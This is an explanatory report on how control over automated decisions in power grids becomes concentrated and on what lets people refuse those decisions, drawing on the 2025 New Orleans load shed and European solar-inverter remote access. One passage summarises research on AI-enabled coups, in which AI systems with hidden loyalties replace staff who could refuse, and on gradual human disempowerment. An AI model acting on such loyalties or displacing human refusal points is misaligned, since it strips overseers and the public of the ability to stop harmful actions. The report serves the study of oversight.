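# Concentrated control of automated decisions in critical infrastructure and the human ability to refuse them

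## What it takes to refuse an automated action

*Critical infrastructure* means the systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as electricity, payments and transport. Software now makes or prepares many of the decisions that keep these systems running, including which power line carries more current, which payment goes through and when a traffic light changes. Much of this software is ordinary automation based on fixed rules and numerical models, and some of it is artificial intelligence. Somebody holds *decision authority*, the power to determine which action the system takes, and the holder may neither own nor operate the equipment. *Concentration* means that a few people, organisations or software systems hold this authority over many assets. Law and procedure usually give someone the right to stop an action, but practical conditions determine whether that person can use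 it. A power cut in Louisiana in May 2025 illustrates these conditions.

### The New Orleans load shed

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinates the high-voltage grid for many utilities in the central United States, including Entergy, which serves New Orleans. North American grid rules give MISO the highest authority over real-time operation in its region. On 25 May 2025, twelve generating units and a major transmission line were out of service, and MISO's software showed that losing one more line would badly overload another.

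At 4:20 p.m., according to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), MISO telephoned Entergy's transmission control centre in Jackson, Mississippi, and ordered the operators to shed 500 megawatts of load by disconnecting customers around New Orleans and nearby Slidell. The operators had reason to doubt the order. Three days earlier Entergy had proposed rerouting power through the network instead, and just before 1 p.m. that same day MISO staff had agreed that this would remove the problem entirely. Entergy's own model still showed that it would. At 4:25 the operators called back to ask about rerouting, and MISO told them for the first time that it would not work. They began disconnecting customers at 4:33, and by 4:53 the overload had fallen below MISO's emergency threshold. Entergy cut 458 megawatts in all and restored power to the last customers at 10:41 p.m. Axios' *Entergy,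 grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reported that about 100,000 customers lost power.

Neither company's account mentions AI. MISO staff read the output of simulation software and passed on an order by phone. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to Louisiana's utility regulator, puts the order one minute later than Entergy does and says that without the cut, outages might have cascaded. Both companies had their own conduct to defend. Entergy stresses how vague the order was, while MISO stresses that it followed its procedures.

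An automated decision moves through measurement, recommendation, approval and execution to an effect that nobody can undo. In Louisiana, instruments on the grid fed measurements into a computer model. An engineer can challenge a reading or a model at this stage, but there is no action yet to refuse. The recommendation came from a study. When MISO's model predicts that a failure would push a line beyond 125 per cent of its emergency rating, staff try to establish within 15 minutes whether outages would spread and cut off more than 1,000 megawatts of load. If they cannot finish in time, MISO treats the case as an emergency anyway. Entergy reports that the study on 25 May reached no solution, while MISO says a study identified the danger. If Entergy is right, the lack of a result was enough to prompt the order.

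MISO's staff could have withheld approval of the order, and Entergy's staff could have refused to carry it out by leaving the circuit breakers closed. Approval and execution were each a *refusal point*, a moment when an identifiable person can still stop an action before its effects become irreversible. After the breakers opened, Entergy could restore the current but could not undo the hours already spent without power.

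More automation would have removed one of those moments. MISO could have opened the breakers itself with a *remote command*, an instruction sent over a network that changes the behaviour of equipment owned by someone else, and the operators in Jackson would have found out afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, makes the general point that delegating permission to act directly can remove an opportunity to review the action first.

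### Five conditions of a practical veto

On paper, Entergy could refuse. *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017), the grid rule that governs such orders, requires a utility to comply unless it physically cannot or unless compliance would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A *formal veto* is a right to stop an action, established by law, contract or procedure. It becomes a *practical veto* only when its holder also has the information, the time, the technical means and a tolerable alternative. A practical veto therefore has five conditions, counting the authority itself, and if any of the other four is missing, the holder can have a formal veto but be unable to use it.

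Research on AI oversight has produced a similar list. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts all four and adds advice on job design, on the grounds that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Self-control and intentions belong to the person on duty, while the five conditions describe that person's position, which is what concentrated control would affect.

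**Information.** Entergy's model contained only a simplified version of the neighbouring utilities' networks, whereas MISO's contained them in full. Entergy's model showed no need to cut anyone off, MISO's showed a regional danger, and nobody in Jackson could check which was right. A refusal would have been a guess and, if MISO was right, a *false stop*, the refusal of an action that should have gone ahead. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Someone without that knowledge can still refuse, but has no grounds for deciding when to, and will tend to defer to whoever has the more complete model.

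**Time.** Grid operators usually have 30 minutes to correct a violation of this kind, and MISO's study can take half of that time. Entergy's staff took 13 minutes from the order to the first disconnection, including the call about rerouting. Entergy argues that the 30-minute limit did not legally bind it that day, because MISO had declared the emergency on the spot instead of defining the limit in advance, but that its staff were right to act as if it did. When a system acts faster, the right to refuse can disappear altogether. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an override that is available for only a split second, too short for anyone to press the button. Limited human attention shortens the usable time further.

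**Authority.** People can hold a formal veto without knowing how far it reaches. Entergy's operators, unsure whether the rules let them even question a vague order, relayed it word for word to the company's distribution centre, where staff pointed out that Slidell belonged to another utility, Cleco. The team that drafted the standard had explained that it does not forbid questions. However, its listed grounds for refusal do not include a belief that the order is mistaken, which is the ground an operator with a conflicting model would most want to use. Paperwork can also weaken authority. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who must file a report after every override, and fears having no good explanation, may let a bad output pass.

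**Technical means.** Entergy controlled the breakers, so its staff could refuse the whole order by doing nothing. Refusing part of it was harder. Entergy ranks its local lines by how much public safety depends on the customers connected to them, so that staff can cut the critical ones last. But its load-shedding tool did not include 500 megawatts of load, and six minutes after starting, the distribution staff had removed only 75. The transmission operators took over and opened breakers on larger lines, chosen to relieve the overloaded one. This was faster, but staff could no longer choose line by line which customers to spare. When the action is commanded remotely, even refusing all of it takes equipment, because it proceeds unless somebody can block the signal. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option". A contractual right to disconnect from a system is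 also a pseudo-option if nobody has installed the switch.

Refusing an order also requires **a bearable alternative**. Even with everything else in place, the operators would have risked a cascade by refusing, if MISO was right. The neighbouring grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), had given a similar order in northwest Louisiana a month earlier. According to SPP (2025), cutting 140 megawatts, which left about 30,000 customers without power for some six hours, averted the possible loss of about 2,000 megawatts. The 2,000-megawatt figure is SPP's own estimate, and nobody can check it against a blackout that did not happen. But an operator who receives such an order has no better estimate, and will obey even a doubtful order when refusing is said to risk losing fourteen times as much power as obeying would cut.

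One fair objection to counting this as a condition is that Sterz and colleagues treat an unattractive option as a real one. By that standard, Entergy's operators were free to refuse. The standard seems right for moral responsibility, which their definition builds on, but it works less well as a test of a safeguard. If refusing always means risking a regional blackout, nobody will refuse on a suspicion, and a wrong order will get through as easily as a right one.

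Refusal is bearable when there is a *fallback*, a way for the service to continue, usually at lower capacity, after someone switches off the automated system. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a day of electricity shortage with and without one. The ordinary controller, which minimised a weighted cost, left 76.51 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, 49.72 of them among customers with medical or accessibility needs. With a prepared fallback that capped unequal treatment, the total was the same, but only 14.22 megawatt-hours fell on that group. Relative to demand, harm to the group fell from 5.61 times that of other customers to 0.69 times. The simulation supports only the narrow claim that a fallback prepared in advance can keep the harm of refusal low for the people an automated decision would hurt most. The data were synthetic, and the design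 held the total constant. A numerical threshold triggered the fallback, whereas a real city would depend on a person, so the simulation doesn't show whether anyone would refuse.

Entergy's rerouting plan was the closest thing to a fallback on 25 May, but five minutes after the order, the operators learned that it would not work as one. The plan went into use at 6:18 p.m. to help restore power, and it helped avoid another power cut the next day.

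### Control, and where the human stands

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as "an effective capacity, vested in identifiable people and institutions". Under this definition, they must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action while stepping in can still change the outcome. A power to warn, audit or recommend does not qualify. Those who hold the capacity must also be accountable if they fail to use it when they should.

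Rosenbacke and colleagues then divide control into two kinds. Technical control is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that somebody should do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, but a working switch doesn't help if nobody is in a position to order its use. In Jackson the breakers worked, and the weakness was institutional. Rosenbacke and colleagues write about companies that build frontier AI, for which they propose named decision-makers and a supervisor with power to stop work. They argue from theory and from older institutions, and do not test their scheme. They hold that their conditions are not specific to AI, and the Louisiana case supports this. Their list includes independence and accountability, which the five conditions leave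 out. It omits the availability of an alternative, without which even an independent and well-informed person may have to approve the action.

A second set of terms describes the human's role in relation to the machine. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What the human does | If the human does nothing | Use that Sharma and Pursiainen suggest |
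|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Takes no part in individual decisions; designers build in limits and a fallback beforehand | The action goes ahead | Balancing load within milliseconds, halting a cascade of electrical failures |
| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | The action goes ahead | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| In the loop | Approves each high-impact action | The action does not happen | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
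| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | The system acts within the limits already set | Crises and disaster recovery |

The paper treats the difference between "on the loop" and "in the loop" as the crucial one, because human approval is part of the decision only when the human is in the loop. This difference determines what happens when a supervisor is distracted or unsure. A single installation can combine the two modes, with software stabilising voltage on its own while an engineer approves each step of a restoration.

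The modes show where a person could refuse an action, but not whether anyone can do so in practice. Entergy's operators in Louisiana were in the loop, in the sense that no customer lost power until they acted, but they had very little room to refuse. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, makes a similar objection in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*. He argues that a reviewer can satisfy the requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. His opinion piece is about federal agencies and gives no cases, but the Entergy operators are an example of the problem he describes.

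### What a person can refuse

Refusing one action, switching a system off and declining to take part are different acts. An operator who keeps a breaker closed when the software proposes opening it refuses one action, but the software keeps running and may propose the same thing a minute later. Switching the system off stops all its later actions, including useful ones, so it requires a fallback that can keep the service running for as long as the system is off. Someone who declines to take part keeps their own equipment out of the system's control, while the system continues to operate for everyone else.

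Mushkani proposes that the maximum length of a pause depend on who orders it. A duty engineer facing immediate danger could pause an algorithm for up to four hours. A municipal controller could pause it for 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed thresholds, and a civic board could pause it for up to 30 days for lasting harm. In each case a tested fallback replaces the algorithm, so someone must have prepared and tested that fallback long before the dispute.

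Anyone who doesn't want to take part has to decline even earlier. When Entergy's companies joined MISO, years before the order of 25 May, they agreed to follow its instructions as coordinator. Some of their customers have signed contracts that let Entergy interrupt their supply with notice. A household in New Orleans can turn down such a contract but still lose power in an emergency.

Concentration could affect all five conditions, for better or worse. Because MISO coordinates many utilities, it has a model of the whole region, and that model showed a danger that Entergy's did not. The disagreement came to light because the two companies used different models. Had both relied on the same one, they could have had a *shared blind spot*, an error that several reviewers make because they depend on the same data, model or supplier. That would also have weakened any *distributed veto*, an arrangement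 in which several independent people or bodies can each refuse an action or their part in it. For power grids, financial markets and transport, the question is how the information, time, authority, technical means and alternatives of the people who might refuse will change as fewer organisations and fewer pieces of software gain decision authority over more equipment.

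## How control over automated decisions comes into few hands

Owning equipment, having technical access to it and deciding what it does are separate, and any of the three can become concentrated without the others. In Louisiana, Entergy owned the circuit breakers and could operate them, but MISO held the decision authority. A household with solar panels owns its equipment, but the manufacturer often has *technical access*, the ability to send a command that the equipment will carry out. One company may be able to switch off equipment that belongs to a hundred thousand households, even though a register of owners would show no concentration. Technical access becomes decision authority when its holder uses it and nobody else can block the result, even if no law or contract gave the holder that right.

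Decision authority gathers by at least four routes. All four start from sensible decisions about cost, coordination or scarce staff, and none requires AI.

### Merging control rooms

Staffing a control room desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, however little equipment the desk controls. That is more than four full-time jobs, before holidays and training. Two small utilities can therefore save money by sharing a desk. They might begin by exchanging measurements, then let one control room cover both areas at night, and finally close the other room. Before the merger, an action across both areas needed somebody in each room to carry it out. Afterwards one team can do all of it, and the closed room's shift supervisor, who could have refused to carry out half, is no longer involved in the decision.

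Merging control rooms can also improve coordination. Poor coordination between grid operators helped the 2003 North American blackout spread. Entergy only partly merged its control when it joined MISO. MISO took over authority for regional emergencies, but operators in Jackson still controlled the switches and could refuse to use them.

Separate control rooms also used to limit the damage one mistake could do. According to the consultancy DNV in SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), traditional power plants generally stay below 1.5 gigawatts (GW), and each has a control system isolated from those of other plants, even plants with the same owner. An error or an intruder in one system could therefore affect about 1.5 GW at most. If one system controlled ten such plants, a single command could affect up to 15 GW, even if the plants' ownership had not changed.

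### Suppliers that keep remote command

Manufacturers have good reasons to stay connected to equipment they have sold. They can fix security flaws, diagnose faults without sending a technician, and support small installers who have no specialists of their own. But a connection set up to monitor performance can also carry new settings and software. Because an update can change what a machine does, a supplier that can install updates has some remote control over the machine, even if it has no direct way to switch it off.

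Changes that used to require a technician's visit are now made remotely, so the technician no longer has a chance to refuse them. Owners also lose that chance unless the equipment requires their consent before each change, and even then few could judge a software update.

A service can keep running when a remote connection to it is cut. Attackers got into the IT systems of the wind turbine manufacturer Nordex in March 2022 and of the turbine maintenance company Deutsche Windtechnik in April 2023. DNV reports that the remote connections to the wind farms went down immediately both times, and that the farms kept running because other companies operated them.

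### One model or cloud service for many operators

Operators can keep their own control rooms, staff and rights of refusal and still depend on the same supplier. A good forecast or network model takes data and specialists that a small operator may not have, so several operators buy the same one. Each then checks proposed actions against that model, so any error in it affects all their checks. Every operator keeps its formal veto, but its engineers lose the practical ability to refuse a mistaken action when only a separate model would have given them a reason to object.

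A shared cloud service can create a different problem, because it may carry commands as well as advice. Solarman, a cloud application for managing solar installations, has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity, according to DNV. The security company Bitdefender found flaws that let an intruder take over any account on the platform. Owners and installers with no other connection to each other would all have been exposed at once. The flaws concerned account security, and DNV does not mention AI. Banks that depend on the same technology suppliers have a similar weakness.

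### Thresholds set upstream

Local staff lose control of some decisions years before those decisions take effect. Under the European standard EN 50549, a solar installation must disconnect if the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, falls below 47.5 or rises above 51.5. It must also disconnect if the voltage stays below 85 per cent or above 110 per cent of its nominal value for an extended period. A committee agrees the limits, manufacturers program them, and installers choose the settings. When the frequency crosses a limit, the equipment disconnects without approval from anyone on site. The committee members were the last people who could have objected, and they agreed the limits without a specific emergency to consider.

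Fixed limits are attractive because they work quickly, protect equipment and need no staff, but they can also restrict what people can decide. Under MISO's rule, a study that is unfinished after 15 minutes becomes an emergency, which left staff little to decide once that time had passed.

Identical limits also make many machines act together. DNV warns that someone who manipulated enough inverters could push the local voltage or frequency outside the permitted range, which would make other generators nearby disconnect too. But leaving the settings to local people is also risky. In 2023, solar customers in Romania used installers' login details to disable a function that let utilities reduce solar output when the grid's voltage was high. This increased the customers' earnings but deprived the utilities of a way to protect the network.

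### Two measures of concentration

Two numbers make these changes easier to compare. The first is the *capacity under one command*, the most capacity that a single instruction can change before anyone else can step in. It depends on technical access, so a company's sales or assets are only a rough guide to it. The second is the number of independent people who can stop that command.

The second number should include only people who can in practice veto the whole command. A homeowner who can unplug a 10-kilowatt installation has a real veto over that installation, but withholding one gigawatt would take 100,000 such homeowners. Whether people count as independent also depends on what might go wrong. Two supervisors who use the same model count as two checks against a typing error but only one against an error in the model, because that error can mislead both. If they also answer to the same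 manager, they count as one check against a bad order from that manager.

MISO's order in Louisiana covered 0.5 GW. Two groups could formally stop it, but in practice the number was closer to one, because nobody in Jackson could check MISO's model. An order covering far more capacity might be safer than this one if several people could actually stop it.

### Solar inverters in Europe

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. DNV's report on the security of these devices came out in April 2025. The trade association SolarPower Europe commissioned the report, the European Inverter Forum gave technical input, and the association's board adopted the result, according to its press release *New report* (2025). The case concerns remote control in general, since a malicious command would have the same effect whether a person, a simple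 script or an AI system sent it.

A rooftop inverter typically reaches the internet through the building's router or a SIM card and sends data to the manufacturer's cloud service. The manufacturer, the installer and the owner log in through an app or a web portal. *Aggregators*, companies that sell the combined output of many small installations, generally connect through a software interface that the manufacturer also provides. The manufacturer therefore controls how much access everyone else has.

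In solar installations below 1,000 kilowatts, DNV finds that owners usually have access only to basic functions and installers can generally reach only the systems they installed. The local grid operator has no direct access. The manufacturer can typically start and stop the inverter, change its output, alter its voltage and frequency settings and replace its software. If a manufacturer sent a harmful command to all its rooftop inverters at once, no outsider DNV describes could stop it on all of them. At large solar farms, operators usually end the manufacturer's direct access once the plant is running and check incoming commands, although the manufacturer still supplies updates.

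DNV chose 3 GW because the European grid requires that much control reserve, which is capacity held ready to cover a sudden loss. It rates any smaller loss as insignificant. It estimates that losing 10 GW would most likely set off a cascade of outages, but says that the precise limit needs more research and probably varies between parts of the grid. Real events suggest that 3 GW is a cautious figure. When two French nuclear plants tripped together in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW and its frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which automatic disconnection of customers begins.

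The grid was also quite resilient to sudden losses of generation in DNV's simulations, and DNV was more concerned about voltage. Inverters can help hold voltage steady by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*. An attacker who rapidly switched many of them between supplying and absorbing it could make the voltage swing and trip the protection on larger generators. DNV could not establish how far or how quickly existing equipment would correct these swings. It withheld the scenarios, assumptions and detailed results as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check the claim that manipulating 3 GW could have serious effects.

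No public register shows how much capacity each inverter manufacturer can reach, so DNV estimated it from inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023, which totalled about 350 GW. It assumed that each manufacturer could command 70 per cent of its inverters or send them new software. On that basis, it counted more than a dozen manufacturers well above 3 GW, 13 above 5 GW and seven above 10 GW.

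DNV's published shipment figures do not quite support the last two counts. Multiplied by 0.7, the figures give twelve manufacturers above 5 GW and six above 10 GW. The six are Huawei with about 80 GW, Sungrow with 38, SMA with 21, SolarEdge with 17.5, and GoodWe and Fronius with about 12 each. Huawei's figure is roughly 27 times the European reserve. SMA, SolarEdge and Fronius are not Chinese, so the concentration is not confined to China.

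The 70 per cent figure is a larger source of doubt. DNV chose it as a cautious guess at the share of homes and small businesses whose installations are online, and thought the real share was above 90 per cent. But it applied the figure to each manufacturer's whole fleet, including large solar farms, which manufacturers usually cannot access directly. Rooftops hold about 65 per cent of Europe's solar capacity. If only rooftop inverters counted, and every manufacturer had the same mix, four manufacturers would exceed 10 GW and twelve would exceed 3 GW. The finding that about a dozen manufacturers exceed 3 GW is therefore fairly robust, but the number above 10 GW depends heavily on the assumptions.

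Other choices push the estimates up. DNV treated any remote access as full control, although it notes that many brands restrict what a connection can do. Some inverters shipped since 2015 may no longer work, and solar panels reach their full capacity only in strong sunshine. DNV says its assumptions are meant to bound the worst case, so the results are estimates of how much capacity a manufacturer might reach, not measurements.

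DNV's risk ratings also rest on judgement. It scored each threat from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, then multiplied the three scores. Direct control with the manufacturer's cooperation scored 5 for impact, 5 for ease and 1 for likelihood, which gave it a rating of 25. The likelihood score was low because DNV knew of no precedent and thought such an act could amount to a declaration of war. The press release describes three of the 14 risks as critical, but the report's "critical" band starts at 40 and no risk was rated above 36.

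### Who raises the alarm, and on what evidence

SolarPower Europe represents companies throughout the solar industry, which benefit from security rules that let solar power keep growing. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), which has publicised the risk more forcefully, represents European manufacturers, who would gain if their Chinese competitors lost access to the market. In PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*, ESMC secretary general Christoph Podewils said that Chinese-made inverters served over 200 GW of European capacity and that Europe had "effectively surrendered remote control" of much of its electricity infrastructure. The capacity figure is consistent with DNV's data, in which Chinese brands account for about 226 GW of shipments. His conclusion goes further than the data because he assumes that all of those inverters can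 be controlled remotely.

DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reported no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. DNV looked for hidden access in its own security tests and found no direct evidence of an intentional backdoor. DW also cited a 2025 Reuters report that US officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Such devices would widen access, but their presence does not show that anyone has used them.

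Outside attackers are a more concrete threat. In December 2025, an attack on Poland's grid targeted traditional power plants as well as wind and solar sites, according to PV Tech's *‘A growing sense of threat’ underpins EU’s cybersecurity act revision* (2026). A successful attack could reportedly have cut power to up to 500,000 people. The article links the attack to Sandworm, a group associated with Russian intelligence, and does not report any involvement by an inverter manufacturer.

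### Reducing what one command can reach

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament adopted a law banning remote control of solar and wind installations above 100 kilowatts by manufacturers from countries it considers high-risk. The law applied to new installations from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply. Customers can still buy these manufacturers' equipment, but a third-party company has to handle remote maintenance and updates. That company can refuse a harmful update if its staff recognise it, but DNV warns that even a review of the source code can miss malicious instructions. The law does not cover most home installations, which fall below the 100-kilowatt limit. If one maintenance company served the whole country, it would hold much of the access that the manufacturers had lost.

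In April 2026 the European Commission instead adopted guidance against spending EU funds on projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers, including companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control. The guidance also covers the equivalent equipment in battery storage. A spokesperson told pv magazine that Europe already faced "concrete risks that require immediate mitigation" (*EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, 2026). Investors and the renewables industry asked for more time, but the Commission would not move the deadline for grid-connected projects, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). That deadline passed on 1 November 2026.

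The guidance sets a condition for funding but does not ban imports. It still covers a good part of the market, because the European Investment Bank financed about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper also cited a solar association as saying that operators of existing systems must gradually change suppliers. DW reported that installed Chinese inverters can stay, which fits better with a rule about what EU money may buy. If DW is right, the guidance limits how much more access these manufacturers can gain but does not reduce the access they already have.

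A Commission official told DW that European-made inverters would cost roughly 2 per cent more. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects EU restrictions on inverters to reduce the bloc's solar and storage installations by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026).

DNV's report for SolarPower Europe proposes placing a regulated intermediary, such as a grid operator or an aggregator, between the manufacturer and the inverter. Only the intermediary would be able to start the inverter, stop it or change its output. Germany has begun to build a similar system for large electrical loads, in which the local grid operator approves a control command before it takes effect. Many of Germany's more than 800 small municipal utilities would not have the staff for the extra work. DNV suggests that aggregators could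 take it on, which might again put control of many installations in one place.

| Measure | Effect on capacity under one command | Effect on who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's access limits | Moves from manufacturer to maintenance company | Adds the maintenance company |
| EU funding guidance | Slows growth for high-risk suppliers | None |
| Regulated intermediary | May gather at the intermediary | Adds the intermediary, and the grid operator if its approval is necessary |
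| Cap on capacity per control system | Falls to the cap | None directly |
| Software updates in batches | Falls to one batch at a time | Gives staff time to notice a fault and halt the rest |

DNV also wants a way to cut all communications and put inverters into a predictable emergency mode. Refusing further commands would then no longer mean losing all the solar power. Uri Sadot, who chairs SolarPower Europe's work on digitalisation, told PV Tech that operators of large plants can use a stronger firewall or inspection routine to compensate for an inverter they do not trust.

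EU policy may still change. An expert group that advises the Commission but does not speak for it has recommended restricting high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026). A draft described in *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) would target particular companies instead of countries of origin.

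Both approaches determine which companies may control inverters remotely, but not how much capacity one company may control. Podewils himself told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". If SMA, a German company, took over all of Huawei's European installations, it could remotely control about 100 GW by DNV's method. European courts and regulators could hold SMA to account more easily than a Chinese company, which would improve security. But a mistaken update or a stolen password could still affect all 100 GW, and the households that own the inverters would be no better able to stop it.

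## How the number of people who can refuse affects what is stopped

Disconnecting part of a city used to require workers at the switches, much as clearing a public square required soldiers. These workers and soldiers could refuse, which limited what a company or ruler could do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI systems able to do the same work would remove that dependence. A leader could replace staff who might refuse with systems that obey one person. Somebody could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then adopt.

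Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to take power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need human work. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on taxes on their labour has a reason to keep them represented. If AI does most of the work, that pressure weakens even if people keep all their formal rights. Competition would drive the change, because companies that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to those that did not.

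Both arguments concern AI systems far more capable than the software in the Louisiana control rooms, and neither is based on measurements of how often people refuse. But a narrower version of them already holds for ordinary automation, because a remote command can open breakers that operators would otherwise open themselves.

But people who could refuse often comply. Entergy's operators doubted their order and carried it out anyway. Kulveit and colleagues concede that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide. They reply that even those systems relied on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That kind of restraint works over years, so it offers little protection against a single order carried out in an afternoon.

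In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, in the 1960s, 26 of 40 men went to the highest setting of a machine that they were told gave electric shocks to another volunteer. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only four of 40 went that far. When someone else worked the switch and the volunteer had a lesser task, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the differences suggest that refusal depends on whether people see others refuse and on how directly they take part, and an engineer who approves one step of a largely automated process takes part indirectly.

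Requiring many people to carry out a decision protects the public only if enough of them would refuse. The number needed depends on what each refusal can stop.

### When one refusal stops everything

Suppose n reviewers each judge a proposed action independently, and any one of them can stop all of it. If each reviewer stops a harmful action with probability p, all n let it through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one stops it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

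The inputs here and in the examples below are hypothetical. With p at 0.3, one reviewer stops 30 per cent of harmful actions and five stop 83 per cent. Extra reviewers also stop more good actions. If each reviewer stops 2 per cent of good actions, five stop 9.6 per cent. Requiring more than one refusal to stop an action reduces the share of both harmful and good actions that five reviewers stop.

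| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 2% |
| Five reviewers, one refusal is enough | 83% | 9.6% |
| Five reviewers, two must refuse | 47% | 0.4% |
| Five reviewers, three must refuse | 16% | Under 0.01% |

Blocking an action when at least two of five reviewers refuse it stops more harmful actions than a single reviewer would, and blocks fewer harmless ones. Requiring a majority to refuse stops fewer harmful actions than a single reviewer would, because each of these reviewers misses most harmful actions and three of them will seldom catch the same one.

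The percentages don't show how rare harmful actions usually are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 proposed actions are harmful. One reviewer stops three of the ten, along with about 200 good actions. Five reviewers with separate vetoes stop about eight harmful actions and 960 good ones. If two must refuse, they stop about five harmful actions and 38 good ones. Moving from two required refusals to one therefore prevents three or four more harmful actions and causes about 920 more false stops, or roughly 256 for each additional harm prevented. That is worthwhile if the harm is a continental blackout and a false stop means a ten-minute delay, but it may be a terrible choice if a false stop leaves a failing power line in service.

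In an emergency, wrongly blocking an order can easily do more harm than wrongly obeying it. SPP estimated that refusing its order in northwest Louisiana would have risked a far larger power cut than obeying caused. If any one of five people could have blocked such orders, they would have blocked more mistaken orders, but also more that prevented something worse. A system that needs to let any one person veto its ordinary actions may need a different rule for emergencies.

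### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that for half of all harmful actions, the five reviewers depend on the same faulty data and so all make the same decision. They stop 30 per cent of those actions and 83 per cent of the others, or 57 per cent overall.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. Five more would raise the share of harmful actions stopped from 57 to 64 per cent, and no number of them could raise it above 65, because they would all share the same blind spot. A single extra reviewer with separate data would raise it to 70 per cent, even if that person also missed seven harmful actions in ten.

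Treating the five people as one person in the blind spot is an optimistic assumption. If the shared data hid the problem completely, they would stop nothing there, and the overall figure would be 42 per cent.

A company therefore has some reason to keep a second model, even one worse than its usual model (Entergy's was less complete than MISO's), as long as someone with a veto looks at it. Using only the better model would improve the average forecast but could let more harmful actions through.

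### Refusing only one's own share

Most people in a large system can refuse only their own part of an action, so how much of it is stopped depends on how many of them refuse.

Suppose somebody wants to switch off 10 GW of generating capacity at once, and harm follows if the grid loses more than 3 GW, the control reserve that the European grid holds. In one arrangement, a single firm commands all 10 GW. In another, ten firms command 1 GW each and decide independently, so harm follows if at least four of them comply. The table gives the chance of harm in both arrangements, and the last column gives that chance if each of the ten firms could veto the entire action.

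| Chance that each firm complies | One firm, 10 GW | Ten firms, each refusing only its own share | Ten firms, each with a veto over the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | Under 0.001% |

If each firm has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, splitting a single firm into ten makes harm almost certain. The single firm's refusal would prevent the entire loss. Among ten firms, seven must refuse to keep the loss within 3 GW, and on average only three will. Splitting the firm lowers the chance of harm only if each of the ten has more than about a 73 per cent chance of refusing.

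Dividing the same capacity among thousands of owners would make the result even more predictable, because the amount switched off would stay close to the average. That average is about 7 GW if owners comply 70 per cent of the time, which is always too much, and about 2 GW if they comply 20 per cent of the time, which is nearly always tolerable. With so many owners, the result no longer depends on the chance outcome of one decision, but this helps only if the average owner would refuse.

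The amount of power that must be lost to cause harm matters as much as firms' willingness to refuse. If harm required a loss of more than 7 GW, at least eight of the ten firms would have to comply. With a 70 per cent chance of each firm complying, the risk would be 38 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under one firm. The chance of losing all 10 GW, which DNV thought would most likely set off a cascade, would be only 3 per cent. Splitting control among ten firms could therefore make a moderate disturbance more likely and a catastrophic one much less likely.

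These figures apply when every firm receives the order and each decides independently. In Milgram's experiments, seeing two people refuse made others far more likely to refuse. A firm that publicly refused might have the same effect on its competitors, but secrecy would prevent this. If all the firms install the same faulty update, they behave like the single firm in the first column, however many there are.

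Dispersing control also does not help when each share is large enough to cause harm alone. By DNV's method, about a dozen inverter manufacturers in Europe have shares that large. If each had a 1 per cent chance of sending a disastrous update in a given year, the chance of at least one such update would be about 11 per cent. With a single manufacturer and the same error rate, the chance would be 1 per cent, although the mistake would be far larger.

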